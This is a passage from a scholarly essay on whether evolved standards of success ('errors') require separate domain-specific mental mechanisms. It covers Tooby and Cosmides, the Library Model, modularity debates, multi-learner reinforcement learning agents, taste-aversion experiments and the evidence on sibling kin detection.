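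But suppose she does have one preference, to leave as many descendants as possible. She then needs no others, because she can work out from her records what to eat, whom to avoid as a sexual partner and how much to help her brother. Hume's point therefore shows that a learner needs at least one built-in value, but not that it needs two. The case for many built-in values depends on how little one person can observe. An ordinary woman doesn't have the records, so a desire for descendants would give her little guidance about today's choices. She has to want things that she can recognise when she gets them.

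### The size of the core set

Tooby and colleagues call the values that an animal must start with an "irreducible core set". As with the rat and its food, people can learn other values from these, but they cannot learn the core set itself. Tooby and colleagues think no one can sensibly deny that such a set exists. They write that "the real debate is over how large the core set must be".

Psychologists who allowed for hunger, thirst and sexual motivation already accepted a core set of values, and Hume's point gives them no reason to enlarge it. Research on what infants know about the world doesn't settle how large the set is either. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's proposal that humans have six built-in systems, for objects, numbers, places, forms, agents and social beings. Someone could accept all six and still think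 the core set of values is tiny, because a baby who understands that a hidden block still exists may have no interest in getting it.

To measure the core set of built-in values, Tooby and colleagues suggest starting with a short list and asking whether known kinds of learning could produce everything else people want. If not, researchers should add to the list. On this test, a desire to walk need not be built in, since people walk to reach things they already want. Tooby and colleagues think sex and eating do need separate built-in values, because nobody could choose well in both with the same criteria.

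The test also lets them count domains less arbitrarily. Two areas of life are different motivational domains if no single core value could produce the standards people use in both.

The result depends on what kinds of learning the researcher considers, though. If a short list of built-in values fails to produce some human preference, the list may be missing a value, or the researcher may have underestimated what people can learn. Tooby and colleagues accept that either is possible. But this brings back the weakness they found in the argument about grammar, because a sceptic can hope that somebody will invent a learner that needs fewer built-in values. The weakness affects their estimate of the core set's size, but not their argument that the set exists. They say that close study of a domain often reveals surprisingly many built-in elements, and that psychologists have made very little progress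 on a full list in a century.

### Culture as a larger sample

People can learn from one another, and a community has far more experience than any of its members. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson ask the reader to imagine trying to build a kayak on an Arctic beach from a pile of driftwood and sealskins. Most people would fail, even if they knew what a kayak looks like. Yet Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and that a paddler could keep moving at up to 7 knots in rough, freezing seas.

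Boyd and Richerson see no reason to think humans have an evolved mechanism for building kayaks. A young hunter could try one or two changes to the design, but "small samples and noisy data" would prevent him from improving it much. Each generation copied the boats it saw, and a few people made changes that were slightly more likely to help than to harm. Arctic peoples passed on the necessary skills for at least 80 generations. On this account, general learning can produce very good designs when a population accumulates its results, even if it is weak in any one person.

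The same reasoning applies to incest. If a hundred women each had four children with a brother and four with another man, and pooled their experience, they would almost certainly notice the higher death rate among the brothers' children. A small community would need longer. If it had ten births a year and one in twenty came from incest, it would need about 90 births from incest to detect the difference as reliably as the researcher's study, given how many other births it has for comparison. Those 90 births would take 180 years. Nobody lives that long, but a tradition can last much longer. A taboo could also spread without anyone making the comparison, if families that observe it raise more children and teach it to them.

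Tooby and Cosmides repeat the objection that imitation is useless if the people being imitated don't know what works either. This has less force against Boyd and Richerson, because each hunter in their account has a slightly better than even chance of telling a good boat from a bad one. Over many generations, that is enough to make imitation useful.

Boyd and Richerson accept that people still need an evolved "guidance system" to judge that a boat that floats and is easy to paddle is better than one that leaks. A hunter who didn't care whether he stayed dry or drowned would have no reason to prefer either boat, and neither would anyone who copied him. Culture can therefore supply the experience that one life lacks, but people must already have some values with which to judge it.

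People who cannot check most of what they copy will also copy mistakes, and Boyd and Richerson argue that no evolved psychology could accept all the useful traditions and reject all the harmful ones.

Cain reports a related challenge from Boyd and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Humans live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, which is hard to explain if their minds consist of mechanisms that evolved for life on the African savannah. This is a strong objection to the idea that evolution built in detailed knowledge of how to live, but a weaker one to the idea that it built in values, since people in the tropics and the Arctic all want food, warmth and company and differ mainly in how they get them.

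### Learning what to want from approval

Perhaps children learn what to value from the people around them. Parents smile when a child shares a toy and frown when the child hits a sister, and over the years the child comes to like sharing and dislike hitting. This could explain why people in different societies want such different things.

The explanation assumes that the child prefers smiles to frowns. A child indifferent to both would learn which acts produce which face, but would have no reason to choose one act over another. Tooby and colleagues therefore include a preference for approval over disapproval among the values that must be built in. This answers anyone who thinks children could learn all their values from approval. But it also makes it more plausible that only a small set of values is built in, as opponents of Tooby and colleagues hold, because a child with a desire for approval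 and a few bodily needs might learn nearly everything else.

One of several reasons Tooby and colleagues give for doubting this is that family members' interests conflict. A girl who wanted only her mother's approval would give up 3 units of fitness to give her brother 4, and would lose 1 unit of inclusive fitness each time. Designs that simply adopted other people's values would therefore die out. The argument doesn't rule out a desire for approval that competes with other desires, which is probably closer to what their more careful opponents have in mind.

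Another reason is that behaviour reveals only part of what a person values. A boy who sees his aunt go fishing doesn't see what else she could have done that morning, so he can't tell whether she loves fish or had nothing better to do. Tooby and colleagues think that people can work out what others value only because they already share many values.

They also propose a test. If a motive develops even though other people discourage it, it can't have come from those people. Children refuse foods that their parents urge on them, and many teenagers at religious schools don't adopt the attitudes to premarital sex that their teachers promote. Food is the more convincing example, because a two-year-old who spits out a bitter vegetable is unlikely to be trying to please anyone. Teenagers spend much of their time with other teenagers, whose approval may matter more to them than their teachers' does.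 To pass the test, a motive would have to develop against the wishes of everyone whose opinion the person cares about. Even then, its development would show only that the core set includes something besides approval.

### Selection as a general search

Natural selection is a difficult case for the view that a single general criterion can't lead to the right behaviour in different domains. It began with no information about food, snakes or relatives. Cosmides and Tooby describe a design's contribution to its own propagation as "the exclusive criterion, aside from chance", by which designs became part of the human mind. On their account, this one criterion produced an appetite for food, a fear of predators and a willingness to help relatives that depends on how much the helper would lose.

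*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports a small-scale example from an experiment with evolving robots. Hamilton's original rule accurately predicted the outcome, even though the robots' genetics violated several assumptions usually made with the rule. Evolution could produce behaviour that fits the rule without a separate definition of what counts as an error in dealing with relatives.

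Evolutionary psychologists can reply that selection is not a learner. Designs that leave more copies than others become more common, and nothing has to read a score and decide what to change. This is also how evolution produces preferences despite Hume's gap. Selection does not prefer life to death, but the animals alive today descend from animals whose preferences helped them to survive and reproduce. A brain, by contrast, needs a signal that arrives while the animal is still alive to use it.

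That difference is real, but it concerns whether a learner can access the score, not how general the score is. In the earlier example of sex and help, a learner that could observe how each act affected its fitness needed only one formula and one kind of reward. People can't observe those effects, so Cosmides and Tooby's first reason depends on their second.

Selection works without anyone observing effects on fitness, but it takes a long time and many lives. Boyd and Richerson point out that environments differ too much from place to place, and change too quickly, for selection to have shaped Arctic minds specifically for building kayaks. Selection could give hunters a dislike of cold water and a desire for seal meat, but they had to learn which boats would keep them dry and get them close enough to a seal.

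## Whether separate standards of success require separate mechanisms

If human ancestors needed several built-in standards of success, each standard might have had its own mechanism, with its own way of reasoning and learning about food, mates or relatives. Or one general mechanism might have applied whichever standard suited the occasion, as one judge applies different laws to theft and to divorce. In the last step of their argument, Cosmides and Tooby infer from many definitions of error that there are as many domain-specific mechanisms, so they have to rule out a single general one.

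### The Library Model

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels describes two designs for the human mind. According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the mind consists largely or entirely of "Darwinian modules", innate computing mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems and that all normal people share. In the alternative, which Samuels calls the Library Model of Cognition, most of the innate specialisation lies in what people know. A general reasoning mechanism consults innate bodies of knowledge about objects, numbers or other people, much as one reader can consult a cookery book and a medical dictionary. The model allows for modules in vision, hearing and language, but not in central processes such as reasoning and forming beliefs.

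Samuels separates two senses of "domain-general". In the weak sense, a mechanism is not dedicated to one domain. In the strong sense, which matches Cosmides and Tooby's definition, it also lacks innate domain-specific knowledge and programs, so a mind with only such mechanisms would be a blank slate. A mind whose mechanisms were general only in the weak sense could still begin life with a huge amount of information.

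Cosmides and Tooby's argument about error works against the blank slate. But Samuels replies that a mechanism that is general in the weak sense could have the various standards of error built in from birth, so it would not need to learn them. Hamilton's rule could be innate too. In the earlier example of sex and help, the four scores could be entries in one innate list used by a single decision procedure.

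Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion leaves some room for a procedure that reads an innate list of errors. In a sentence that Samuels quotes, they require specialised mechanisms that "have domain-specific procedures, or operate over domain-specific representations, or both". Such a procedure meets this requirement because it operates over domain-specific representations, whatever else it does.

But the Library Model needs one change before it can supply standards of success. Samuels takes innate knowledge to consist of representations that can be true or false and that are inert until some mechanism uses them. "Fewer children survive when their parents are siblings" is one such representation, and Hume's point was that a person could know such a fact without caring about it. So either the library must contain values as well as facts, or the mechanism that uses it must already have a goal to which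 the facts are relevant. Neither addition requires a separate mechanism for each value. A chess program can store a value of 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn in the same table, and use one search procedure to choose moves based on both.

A value is also useless without some way to recognise what it applies to. Someone who is averse to sex with siblings still has to know who the siblings are, so the Westermarck mechanism would have to keep some record of who shared a household in childhood. Recognising spoiled meat requires a sense of smell. Built-in standards therefore require some specialised machinery. But this machinery classifies people and things, and a single learning process could use all of its results.

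### Born knowing a lot

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His earlier work had made "module" a common term in psychology, chiefly for systems that can use only part of the information in the mind, a property he called encapsulation. For example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system evidently cannot use everything the person knows.

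Fodor objected that innateness and modularity are independent. If a person could not have learned something from experience, that is a reason to think it is innate, but not that it belongs to a module. In a passage that Tooby and colleagues quote, Fodor writes that there can be "perfectly general learning mechanisms that are born knowing a lot". Fodor was writing about what people cannot learn from experience, but his point applies equally to standards of error, which a general mechanism could also have from birth.

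Tooby and colleagues agree that innateness and encapsulation are different. They note that driving may become encapsulated although nobody is born able to drive. But they find the idea of a general mechanism with a lot of innate knowledge "baffling". If a learner knows from birth that it had a mother, that there are two sexes and that it should avoid open sores on other people, it is better prepared for a world where these things are true or useful than for one where they are not. It is therefore not general across all the worlds it might have been born into.

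This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it does not show that separate standards of success require separate mechanisms. A satellite navigation system that contains only a map of France is no use in Japan, and in that sense it is specialised, but it uses the same route-finding program in Paris and Lyon. Likewise, a learner with a hundred innate values would not be general on Tooby and colleagues' definition, but it could still have a single learning mechanism.

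Tooby and colleagues use "massive modularity" to mean that the brain has substantially more evolved specialisations than most researchers have believed, and they allow that it may also have some content-independent operations. A supporter of the Library Model could agree with much of this if innate bodies of knowledge count as specialisations.

In *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism*, the philosopher Okasha agrees with Fodor that massive modularity does not follow from the premise that the mind is an adaptation, but argues that Fodor is wrong to add that there is no reason to think human cognition is an adaptation. Someone who accepts both points can hold that natural selection gave people their standards of success and still doubt that each standard has its own mechanism.

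In *Evolutionary psychology versus Fodor* (2007), Frankenhuis and Ploeger call the reasoning about standards of success the "error argument". They discuss it alongside an engineering argument, an argument about what people cannot learn from experience, and an argument about combinatorial explosion. They conclude that the arguments have "considerable force" and that Fodor dismisses them too easily. They may well be right about the error argument as a case against the blank slate, but the engineering argument is the one that bears directly on how many mechanisms a mind should have.

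### Which designs could have evolved

The engineering argument is that different problems often need different solutions, and that a device for one task can be fast and reliable because its design doesn't have to accommodate other tasks. Cosmides and Tooby write that "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Samuels objects that "solution" is ambiguous. If a body of knowledge counts as a solution, one mechanism could use different solutions for different problems. If "solution" means a mechanism, the principle is plausible only when the alternative is a general mechanism that treats every problem the same way. A general mechanism could instead draw on different knowledge for different problems, and Samuels doubts that anyone knows how to show that modules would outperform it.

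Wheeler and Atkinson set out the possibilities by separating the mechanisms in a mind from the information they use. Either can be general or specific, which gives four designs:

| | **General information** | **Domain-specific information** |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose mechanisms** | Blank slate | Library Model |
| **Special-purpose mechanisms** | Specialised procedures with only general facts to work on | Massive modularity |

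They reject both designs that use general information. Their example of such information is that two objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time. This fact applies to a great many situations, but knowing it does little to help an animal find food, escape a predator or get a mate. The further information is from the details of a situation, the less it helps an animal to act well there. The rule to maximise inclusive fitness is also too general to be much help.

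To choose between the two remaining options, the Library Model and massive modularity, Wheeler and Atkinson distinguish two tests that any proposed design must pass. The Minimal Requirement, a ground rule from Cosmides and Tooby, is that the design could have coped with ancestral conditions at all. The Darwinian Requirement is that it outperformed the rival designs present in the population. Cosmides and Tooby claim that a mind with only general mechanisms fails the Minimal Requirement. But the argument about error does not support this claim if general mechanisms can have domain-specific information.

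An early robot called Shakey shows that a general-purpose mechanism can at least work. Shakey moved blocks between rooms, using built-in knowledge of its small world and a planning system based on the General Problem Solver, a program that evolutionary psychologists often cite as a typical general-purpose mechanism. It succeeded, but very slowly and in surroundings where almost nothing moved by itself. Later robots by Rodney Brooks and colleagues, which had separate layers of control for behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and exploring, worked faster and coped with ordinary, changing surroundings. One collected soft-drink cans from laboratories at MIT. Wheeler and Atkinson see this contrast as some evidence that general-purpose mechanisms would have failed the Darwinian Requirement.

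Shakey's slowness is not strong evidence against general mechanisms, because Shakey and Brooks's robots differed in other ways. Shakey built a detailed model of its surroundings in formal logic and then worked out a plan, while Brooks's robots connected sensors to movement much more directly. A specialised block-moving program that reasoned in Shakey's way might have been just as slow. All these robots are decades old, so their speed is a poor guide to the limits of general mechanisms.

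Wheeler and Atkinson also mention a design that falls between the two remaining ones. Evolution might restrict a mechanism that could in principle process any information to one body of information. A mind could then contain several copies of the same general mechanism, each working on a different domain, such as food or kin, without a special procedure for any of them.

### Cheats and false beliefs

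Some experiments seem to show special procedures at work. In the Wason selection task, people see a rule and four cards, and choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule has been broken. Most people do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers. They do much better when it is about a social exchange, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost". They then correctly turn over the cards for the person who took the benefit and the person who did not pay.

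These results alone do not favour special procedures, as Wheeler and Atkinson point out, because a general reasoner that knows about social exchange might produce them. Cosmides therefore tested a switched rule, "if you pay the cost, you take the benefit". The logically correct choice is now to check those who paid and those who did not take the benefit. The great majority of people still checked those who took the benefit and those who did not pay. They were looking for cheats, even though a cheat does not break the switched rule.

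Wheeler and Atkinson think this suggests a special procedure for detecting cheats, though they allow that some unknown general procedure might explain it. The Library Model offers a fairly simple candidate. If people have a stored definition of a cheat as someone who takes a benefit without giving what is required in return, a general search for cases that fit it would lead them to the same two cards. The experiment is better evidence that people have a definition of error for exchange than that a separate processor applies it.

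Samuels finds the same problem in research on how people understand one another's minds. In a standard test, a child watches Sally put a marble in one place and leave. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds usually pass. Many autistic adolescents and adults with IQs in the normal range have considerable difficulty with the test, whereas people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely pass despite average IQs in the 50s and 60s.

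One explanation is that a module for understanding minds is impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome. Another is that a general mechanism draws on a body of knowledge about minds, and that this knowledge is impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that, if the second explanation were right, autistic people could simply learn the missing information. Samuels replied that they could not if the part of the brain that stores it does not work normally. People with Williams syndrome also fail some harder tests of understanding minds, which could mean that they have a partly impaired module or a general mechanism with limited capacity. Samuels concluded that the evidence available in 1998 favoured neither view.

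### What counts as a module

The word "module" has at least two meanings here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that Fodor associated with modules in 1983, including encapsulation, speed, automatic operation and fixed neural architecture. To count as a module in this sense, a system must have most of the nine to an appreciable degree. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), complain that critics who concentrate on such features miss the main reason evolutionary psychologists talk about modules, which is functional specialisation. Evolutionary psychologists use the word for a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job.

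This makes massive modularity much easier to believe, but it also weakens the connection with domains. A memory system that stores information of every kind has a particular job, which it may have evolved to do, yet it helps with food, mates and relatives alike. Barrett and Kurzban nevertheless call domain specificity "a necessary consequence of functional specialization", because a specialised system can process only certain types or formats of information. The memory system is also specific in this sense, since it can store only what reaches it in a suitable form. But a system that accepts only certain formats can still serve many adaptive problems, and the argument about error was supposed to establish a separate mechanism for each adaptive problem.

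*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) goes further and describes the whole debate as a misunderstanding. It distinguishes three levels of describing a mind. At the intentional level, there is a person who has beliefs, makes decisions and directs attention. At the functional level, there is no such person, only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. At the implementational level, there are cells and chemical signals. Descriptions at these levels do not compete. For example, a patient complains of back pain, the doctor explains that a nerve whose function is to relay pain signals is misfiring, and a drug reduces the swelling that presses on the nerve.

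Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor's modules at the intentional level, because they are the parts of the mind that a central "I" does not control. They say that evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where everything is a mechanism. At that level, saying that the mind consists of modules means only that it consists of evolved functions, their by-products and noise, which Pietraszewski and Wertz regard as a direct consequence of natural selection. They recommend that psychologists stop using the word "modularity" without stating the level of analysis.

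Their diagnosis fits part of the dispute with Fodor, but it does not answer Samuels's objection. Samuels notes that evolutionary psychologists do not require modules to be encapsulated, and the Library Model is a claim about mechanisms and the information they use. Both sides of that disagreement make their claims at the functional level. A machine that uses one procedure to read the innate standards of success differs from a machine that uses fifty, whatever the procedures are called.

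Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, makes a similar but broader criticism. Many people on both sides define modules by their domain specificity, not by encapsulation or function alone, so they are not all talking past one another. But domain specificity does not follow from the theory of natural selection. With a few further assumptions, biologists can derive Hamilton's rule from the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait, but they cannot derive a mind full of domain-specific mechanisms from it. Egeland concludes that psychologists need evidence to settle whether the mind has such mechanisms.

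In a footnote, Egeland reports a point from Nettle and Scott-Phillips that applies to Cosmides and Tooby's last step. Evolutionary theorists divide the problem of fitness into parts, such as helping relatives and exchanging favours, and have a theory for each, but there is no reason to assume that the mind has a separate mechanism for each theory.

One example Egeland gives of useful evidence is whether people who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, as they should if a general ability contributes to all of them. This would help show how general people's reasoning is, but it would reveal little about how many standards of success they have, because people with very different abilities can want the same things.

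### One learner or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) separate standards from processors more clearly in an experiment with simulated agents, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They compared an agent with one learner for all its bodily needs to an agent with a separate learner for each need. Their fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments.

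In the 2022 version, the agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water. Each level rises when the agent reaches a square with the matching resource, and falls by 0.004 at every step. All four levels start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. The agent perceives its own levels and the resources in a three-by-three block of squares around it, and can move in four directions. The resources never run out, but an agent that stays beside one of them will run short of the other three. The agent has a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

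The agent with one learner has a neural network that estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. The reward is the reduction in a combined measure of all four needs. The other agent has four smaller networks that receive the same information and learn in the same way, but each gets a reward only for progress on its own need. The agent adds up the four estimates for each move and normally makes the move with the highest total. If the food network's estimates are 3 for moving north and 1 for moving south, and the water network's are 0 and 2.5, the agent goes south, because 3.5 is more than 3. Each agent has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so neither has an advantage in size.

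Across a range of targets, the single learner reliably brought its levels close to where they should be by the end of training. Both agents had the same four built-in targets and differed only in how many learners used them, so Cosmides and Tooby's last step fails here, because four standards of success did not require four processors. The argument about error therefore supports built-in standards, together with whatever an animal needs to recognise when they apply. Anyone arguing for separate processors has to show that they work better.

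Separate learners did work better in these simulations. A learner of this type usually has to move at random for a while to discover its options. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The agent with one learner improved as the period became longer, whereas the agent with four learners did about equally well throughout. With almost no random movement, it matched or beat the single-learner agent's best results. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the food network learns about places that the agent would not have visited in search of food.

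The agent with four learners also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through each of 50 runs per agent, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The agent with four learners kept its other three levels steady, while the agent with one learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. In the 2023 study, agents with separate learners also coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

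Part of the difference after the sudden change may come from the way the researchers combined the needs. For the single learner, total need was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances from the targets. Suppose that one level is 2 below its target and the rest are on target. An improvement to 1 below reduces total need from √(2⁴) = 4 to √(1⁴) = 1, a reward of 3. Once another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the same improvement earns much less:

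√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 225.036 − 225.002 ≈ 0.03

The reward for looking after the other needs has fallen to about a ninetieth of what it was. It is still 3 in the agent with four learners, and it would also have stayed at 3 for a single learner whose score added the four separate needs together. The test therefore compares two scoring formulas as well as two arrangements of learners, and a different general score might have removed some of the single learner's disadvantage.

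The simulation was also limited to a small grid with four needs that did not affect one another, which is very different from the problems of sex, kinship and trade. The researchers chose the targets themselves, so unlike simulations that evolve a reward function, theirs could not show where standards come from. The four networks were copies of one general learner with different rewards, much like the in-between design that Wheeler and Atkinson mention, and had no special procedures for food or water. Their success is evidence for learning about different needs separately, but not for giving each need its own way of learning.

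Separate learners do not always perform better. In *CURIOUS* (2018), a study of agents that learn to pursue several kinds of goal, a single network for all the goals outperformed a set of expert networks. This was probably because the single network could reuse what it had learned about one kind of goal for similar ones, though such networks are also more prone to forgetting. If so, the better design depends partly on how much the goals have in common. Finding water and finding fruit both involve remembering places, so a forager might gain from learning about them together, but knowing where the water is would help little in judging a trading partner.

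The agent had a learner for each need but only one body, so it had to choose one move at a time. Adding the four estimates makes sense only if they are on the same scale. If the food network's estimates in the earlier example were ten times larger, the agent would go north, with a total of 30 against 12.5, however thirsty it was. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that another learner could adjust the weight given to each need. That learner would require its own criterion of success, which would have to cover all four needs.

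## Evolved motives as substitutes for fitness

Dulberg and colleagues gave their simulated agents four targets and a reward for approaching each one. Nobody does this for animals, but according to Cosmides and Tooby, natural selection did it by building motives that respond to proxies. A proxy is something a learner can detect in its lifetime that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. People who wanted food when they were hungry left more descendants than people who did not, so hunger spread, even though a hungry person doesn't need to know anything about descendants.

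### What a motive does

According to Tooby and colleagues, an animal's motives give it goals, settle what it will give up to reach them and how hard it will try, and lead it to plan and act. A forager's hunger makes a full stomach her goal. It sets a trade-off by making honey worth a few stings, and it affects how far she is willing to walk. It also brings to mind the places where she found food before, and starts her hand moving towards a berry.

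A motive also plays a role in learning. When the forager's hunger goes away, she has a sign that the morning's walk was worth repeating. This sign is the reward in the formula for the rat and its levers.

A motive also requires a way to recognise what it applies to. Tooby and colleagues divide the avoidance of snakes into several parts. One part recognises snakes by their look and movement. Another registers how far the snake is from the person, or from someone the person cares about. A third ranks greater distances as better than smaller ones. Many systems use distance, but only this one needs a measure of how bad it is to be a metre from a snake. That measure must still be comparable with other values, because a parent may have to approach a python to pull a child out of its coils.

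A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between them when some are harder to obtain than others. Suppose that honey is worth 10 to a forager and roots are worth 3. A 20 per cent chance of honey is then worth 2 and a 90 per cent chance of roots is worth 2.7, so she should dig for roots. If she hears about a nest that raises her chance of honey to 50 per cent, looking for honey is worth 5, so she should do that instead. People and animals routinely change course in this way. Tooby and colleagues conclude that one part of the motivational system converts fear, disgust, appetite and other motivations to amounts on a single scale.

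Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, calls this common currency valence, meaning how good or bad something seems to the animal at the time. Even bees appear to have something like it, since they weigh the strength of a sugar solution against painful heat.

A common currency is itself a domain-general criterion of success, because an animal that learned to do whatever brought it more valence would apply one standard to food, snakes and mates. Tooby and colleagues can accept this, because on their account many specialised systems compute the valence of each thing before the animal compares them. But it limits what the argument about error can show, because even if no single cue in the outside world reliably indicates success in every domain, a single signal inside the brain may do so.

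### Taste, illness and shock

The experiment in which rats linked sickness to food but not to a light or a sound had a second half, with electric shocks. Together, the two halves show that a single signal of how bad a result was would not be enough for some kinds of learning. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats water that tasted sweet and water that came with a light and a noise when they drank. They punished some rats with electric shocks and made others ill, for example with X-rays. They then tested which kind of water the rats avoided:

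| | Sweet water | Bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| **After illness** | Avoided | Not avoided |
| **After shock** | Not avoided | Avoided |

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper and that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that received shocks learned to avoid pellets of a certain size, and rats that became ill learned to avoid a certain taste.

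The full design is better evidence about standards of success than the half with illness alone, because it varies the punishment as well as the cue. Suppose that shock and illness each gave the rat a reward of −1 and no other information. By the formula for the levers, one bad experience would lower the rat's estimates for sweetness and for the light and noise by 0.1 each, whichever punishment it received. The rats would then have avoided both kinds of water after both punishments. They did not, so their brains must have registered the kind of harm as well as its severity. A single learner could still have learned from both kinds of harm if it had an inherited tendency to blame tastes for illness and sights and sounds for pain.

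The 1966 experiment lacked important controls, according to a later review, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Later experiments included these controls, but mainly in the reviewer's own laboratory, because no other researchers took up the problem.

Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later, an unusually long delay for learning. Carruthers suggests that nausea starts a search of memory for the recent food most likely to have caused it. Someone who vomits in the night after eating a chicken salad may find the thought of chicken repulsive from then on, but still like salad. If they instead associated the nausea with whatever they were doing when it began, they might develop an aversion to their bed. So this motive includes both a score and a way of deciding which earlier act the score belongs to.

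### How people recognise a sibling

No sense organ detects relatedness the way taste buds detect sugar, yet people need to favor relatives when helping and avoid them as sexual partners. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of relatedness, called a kinship index, for each familiar person. In their account, the index affects two separate motives, and a higher estimate increases both willingness to help that person and sexual aversion to them.

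Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn from experience which cues indicate a sibling. To discover that siblings are usually the children one lives with, the child would already have to know who its siblings were. They conclude that the cues must be built in, and they propose two. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is very strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not yet born when its mother cared for an older sibling as a newborn, so it has to rely on how many years they live together while growing up.

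More than 600 people took part. In one group, 154 students reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. Another group ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, among them murder, speeding, and sex or marriage between a brother and sister. The researchers predicted that years of living together would matter mainly for people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn. They found these correlations with years together:

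| | Did not see mother with newborn | Saw mother with newborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping** (287 sibling pairs) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| **Moral opposition to sibling incest** (74 people) | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| **Sexual disgust, ranked** (243 people) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| **Sexual disgust, rated by men** (246 sibling pairs) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation the two measures have in common. Years together therefore account for about 17 per cent of the differences in helping in the first column, and about 6 per cent of those in men's disgust ratings. These relationships are real but modest, so much of how people treat their siblings must depend on other things.

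People who had seen their mother with the newborn reported high levels of helping and aversion however long they had lived with the sibling. People who hadn't seen this reached the same levels only after roughly 14 to 18 years together. Among older siblings, the maternal cue still predicted helping after the researchers controlled for years together, with a correlation of 0.22. Years together predicted almost nothing after the researchers controlled for the maternal cue.

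Lieberman and colleagues infer that helping and sexual aversion draw on the same estimate of kinship, because the same combination of cues affects both. This is the simplest explanation, though selection could also have built two estimators that weigh the cues in the same way. If there is only one, a single mechanism serves two adaptive problems, which fits poorly with the claim that there are as many mechanisms as domains. The two motives would then share kin recognition and differ only in the value attached to it.

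Years together also predicted most of the measures better than people's beliefs about whether the sibling was a genetic relative did. Years together predicted helping and aversion even towards siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) reviews older records from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in groups, and from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. As the proxy would lead us to expect, people raised together in these ways were less likely to marry each other, although they knew they were not related. Those who did marry had fewer children and divorced more often.

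### How strong the kinship evidence is

Lieberman and colleagues could not assign children to families at random, so their results are correlations. People who live together for years may grow fond of each other, which would explain the favours without any estimate of relatedness. But fondness explains the disgust poorly, since it does not usually make people find each other sexually repulsive.

A stable or religious family might both keep children together for longer and teach them to disapprove of incest. To rule out this explanation, the researchers looked at people with siblings of the same sex, and found no relationship between years together and moral opposition to incest (a correlation of −0.01). But this group had only 30 members, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.35. The top of that range is close to the 0.38 measured for siblings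 of the opposite sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, another small study, instead found that years with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

Some of the statistics are also less decisive than they look in the table. The researchers mostly tested for effects only in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. For moral opposition, their test of whether the maternal cue changed the effect of years together fell short of significance. The last row of the table covers only men because women rated sex with a brother as so disgusting that their answers hardly varied. The group without the maternal cue included step-siblings and other unusual cases as well as ordinary younger siblings, so the two columns may differ in more than the cue.

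The results for helping have held up fairly well. Sznycer and colleagues analysed six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and concluded that the evidence supported a role for both cues. They asked residents of a village of about 600 people in Dominica how willing they would be to nurse a sick sibling or serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no effect in any of the samples that tested it. The six samples are not fully independent replications, since Lieberman was one of the researchers. The first Californian sample also has exactly the same age range, average age and spread of ages as the students who answered the questions about helping in 2007, so it probably consists largely of the same people.

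There is less evidence about sexual aversion. Sznycer and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by De Smet's group, which recorded women's facial muscle activity as they imagined sexual acts with a brother. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed more disgust, and the maternal cue again changed the pattern. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that men without the maternal cue were more averse to sibling incest if they were within about three years of their sister's age. This suggests early childhood matters most, whereas Lieberman and colleagues think the total number of years lived together matters. Rantala (2011) reviewed the wider research on how early companions affect sexual preferences and judged the human evidence "fairly weak".

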